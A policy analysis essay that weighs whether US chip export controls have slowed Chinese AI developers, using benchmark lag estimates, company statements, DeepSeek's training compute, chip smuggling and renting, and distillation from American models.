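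The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which used tasks that are not public (CAISI, 2026). It put the model eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested a lag of about two months. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, which nearly every strong model now solves. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The lag was shorter two months later, when CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the June model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

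The gap almost disappears on an index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. On very hard mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

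Newspapers usually report the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6% in June and at an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they shrink when a test becomes easy for all models. On one science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a gap of only six points, but V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

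### What the benchmarks leave out

Developers choose which results to publish, and none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for K3 tested cyber-attacks. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested this ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the American models 28.5.

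The lag may still be shrinking in cyber skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field by mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October.

Benchmarks also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, thinks the real gap may be growing because American companies keep many models to themselves, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using a version of Mythos Preview by late February 2026, but the public didn't get a comparable model, Fable 5, until June. Chinese companies usually publish their best work soon after finishing it, so comparing release dates understates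 the American lead.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. Two countries could have equally good models while one of them could run ten times as many copies.

### Whether the lag moved with the controls

| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | ECI | 14 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | ECI | About 4 |
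| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | ECI | About 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | CAISI | About 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |

The lag has not consistently grown when the controls tightened. It was longest in early 2024, when Chinese developers were still catching up with a model that OpenAI had released in March 2023. A shortage of chips explains little of that lag, because Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s until October 2023. The lag then shrank during the first full year of the stricter rules. It grew again after the H20 ban of April 2025, as would be expected if scarce chips slow Chinese AI, but shrank once more in 2026 while Chinese companies were renting and smuggling chips on a large scale.

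The lag in months also depends on how fast American models improve, because the same gap in points amounts to fewer months when they improve faster. In December 2025 the best American model scored 154 on the ECI and the best Chinese one 145, a gap of about nine points and eight months. Since January 2026 open-weight models have been eight points behind on average, but only four months behind. Epoch AI had measured the top American score as rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, but it rose by about 20 in the year to November 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A shorter lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers have overcome their shortage of computing power.

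### What Chinese developers say

Tencent's statements show that it began to run short of chips during 2025. In May, a month after the H20 ban, its president told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November it said that it would invest less in 2025 than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Its capital spending in the third quarter fell 24% from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan. Tencent is one of the richest companies in China, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the drop.

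Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers as fast as orders were growing. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of its Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation, while his own team was "stretched thin" because delivering the service took most of its compute. He put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20% or less.

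Zhipu, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, is short of money and chips. According to its share prospectus, it paid about 1.1 billion yuan for computing services in the first half of 2025, roughly 70% of its research spending and six times its revenue. In January 2026 it cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level because it could not serve everyone who wanted one.

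Moonshot's engineers wrote in an online question session in November 2025 that they trained on H800s and that American rivals had more and better chips. A year later, the company said it usually releases a major model every six months but expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release as before, the longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

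These companies have reasons to exaggerate their chip shortages. A shortage is a better excuse for a late model than bad management, and it supports requests for government help. But the listed companies can face legal action if they mislead investors, and Tencent's admission was bad news for its shareholders. The complaints also match the expected effects of a shortage, because most concern serving users and running experiments rather than an inability to train a model at all.

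### DeepSeek

Critics of the controls cite DeepSeek most often. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 model, which came out in December 2024.

V3 needed little compute because it uses only part of itself at a time. It has 671 billion parameters, divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only 37 billion of them. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the rule of thumb gives:

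6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's model used only one-eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needed one-eighteenth as many calculations as a model that used them all. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed the data that the model keeps about each conversation to save memory.

The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's paper calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The paper explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also omits salaries and the purchase of the chips. At about $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s used for the run would have cost around $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, though the company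 has not confirmed this.

DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets that month, by training V3 further. It later reported that this stage took about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Reports that a Chinese company had built a leading model for $6 million therefore compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training with other companies' whole budgets. DeepSeek's training was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that training OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as many, though the o1 estimate is much less certain.

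DeepSeek does not claim that efficiency has solved its shortage of computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and promised larger training runs.

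DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. That comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times V3's total. Epoch's rough guess for GPT-5, which CAISI considers about as capable as V4 Pro, is seven times V4 Pro's total. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many users it could serve, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei's new systems arrived.

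The chips used to train DeepSeek's later models are in dispute. The company tried Huawei's Ascend chips for R2, then went back to Nvidia's. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling. Two months later a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. If the official was right, V4 is better evidence of how a company can get restricted chips than of what it can do without them.

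Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, also claims to have managed without Nvidia, training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, alongside a leaked transcript in which Liang discusses Huawei's systems. Even if Meituan's claim is true, few Chinese developers could get that many chips.

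### From a ban to its effect

A ban stops new purchases, but a company keeps the chips it already has. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after the October 2023 rule banned their sale to China. People who cited V3 and R1 as proof that the 2023 rule had failed were judging it by chips sold before it took effect. The two models are better evidence against the 2022 rule, which allowed H800 sales.

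A fixed stock of chips becomes less competitive because the leaders keep buying more. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5 times a year, so a stock that doesn't grow loses more than nine-tenths of its share in three years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in two months. At the same speed, those chips would take about 24 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch's speculative estimate of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

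The delay also gives defenders of the controls an excuse, since they can always say that the effect is still to come. That excuse no longer holds for the H800 ban. Three years later, Chinese developers are training much larger models, so they have found other chips or better methods.

Losing rented chips takes effect much sooner, because the customer has no stock to fall back on. A week after the data-centre rule came into force in November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and to work at DeepSeek. Some of those delays probably began earlier or have another cause, since a week is very short and existing data centres have until February to get a licence.

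### Why the lag is not longer

The short lag is surprising given the size of the compute gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about 27 months to match a model through better methods alone. Seven months of lag would make up for less than a twofold shortage. Something else must account for the remaining factor of five or more, unless the compute gap in the training runs themselves is much smaller than tenfold.

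Original methods probably explain only part of how Chinese developers keep up with less compute. DeepSeek's inventions saved a great deal of compute, but the company published them, so American developers can use them too. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that sharing models and code keeps China near the frontier despite its shortage of compute. Moonshot, for example, has fewer experiments to run if it can read what worked for DeepSeek. Talent is a weaker explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay young researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

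Learning from American models seems to have a larger effect. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this can reduce the compute needed severalfold, which is about the size of the missing factor. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated distillation.

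The importance of distillation varies between companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect answers from Claude. It counted 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Epoch thinks MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained a little over 1 billion, less than the roughly 4 billion needed to distil R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic's counts include only the traffic it detected on its own models.

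Distillation also has limits. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models. On a mathematics test where R1 scored 80%, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. To produce a strong reasoning model, a developer also needs to do its own trial-and-error training, which takes compute. And a distilled model has no obvious way to surpass the model it was distilled from.

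The remaining explanation for the short lag is that Chinese developers have more compute than the rules are meant to allow. Smuggled and rented chips may supply almost half of China's compute. If so, the lag is short because enforcement is weak, and it does not show that compute is unimportant.

The events of November 2026 could help to separate these explanations, but American companies tightened their defences against distillation just as the government restricted rented chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing both restrictions. The two should have different effects. A company that has lost compute would release models less often, keep them smaller and ration its service. One that has lost access to American models' answers could still train large models on time, but they would probably be worse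 at the skills it used to copy, such as working as coding agents. Companies that relied heavily on one source and little on the other should provide the clearest evidence.

### Why there is a lag at all

Chinese developers might be behind even with unlimited access to chips. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, according to the Stanford report, while Zhipu's revenue for the year was $105 million. Mistral, a French developer, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on the ECI, below the 139 that R1 had scored four months earlier. A developer can therefore trail the Americans by more than the Chinese do even when export controls don't restrict it.

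Having plenty of chips does not guarantee success either. Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It scored 133, below the version of V3 that DeepSeek had published the month before.

Lack of money is a better explanation for Zhipu than for Tencent or Alibaba, which could not get enough of the chips they wanted to spend their full budgets. A late start explains the 14-month lag of early 2024, but its effect should fade with time, and no Chinese model has reached the top of the ECI since. Data may matter too. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese developers needed about twice as much data and twice as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result, but there is little public evidence to separate the effects of poor data from those of poor methods.

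### The case that the controls work and the case that they fail

The best case for the controls starts with what Chinese companies themselves have reported. Tencent cut its spending, Alibaba could not fill its orders, and DeepSeek and Zhipu rationed their services. A chip shortage would produce all of these effects. Chinese models have stayed behind since 2023, and the capability gap barely shrank between late 2025 and 2026, even with the help of smuggling, renting and distillation. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the shortage will get worse because demand for compute is growing so fast. It calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

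Anyone who argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI has to explain why the lag is so short after four years. Leaked chips and distillation are a plausible explanation, but then the controls' success depends on enforcement that the government has only just attempted. Part of the lag would probably exist even without the controls, since Mistral also lags and isn't subject to them.

Critics can point to K3, which beat or matched the best American models in several public rankings. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a ranking of text answers, only a week after Sol came out. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) interprets V3 and R1 as signs that China can innovate under constraint, and suggests that the restrictions made openly available models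 more valuable. Critics argue that if China stays within six months of the leader with less than half the chips it would otherwise have bought, the controls have gained little time and had serious drawbacks.

But Chinese companies paid nearly three times the normal price for computing speed, and Moonshot expects to take twice as long over each model without its foreign data centres. Both facts are hard to explain if the critics are right. Distillation supports the critics less than it seems to, because a company that learns from Claude is using the results of American compute. It will stay behind as long as Anthropic trains the better model first, and Anthropic can make copying harder.
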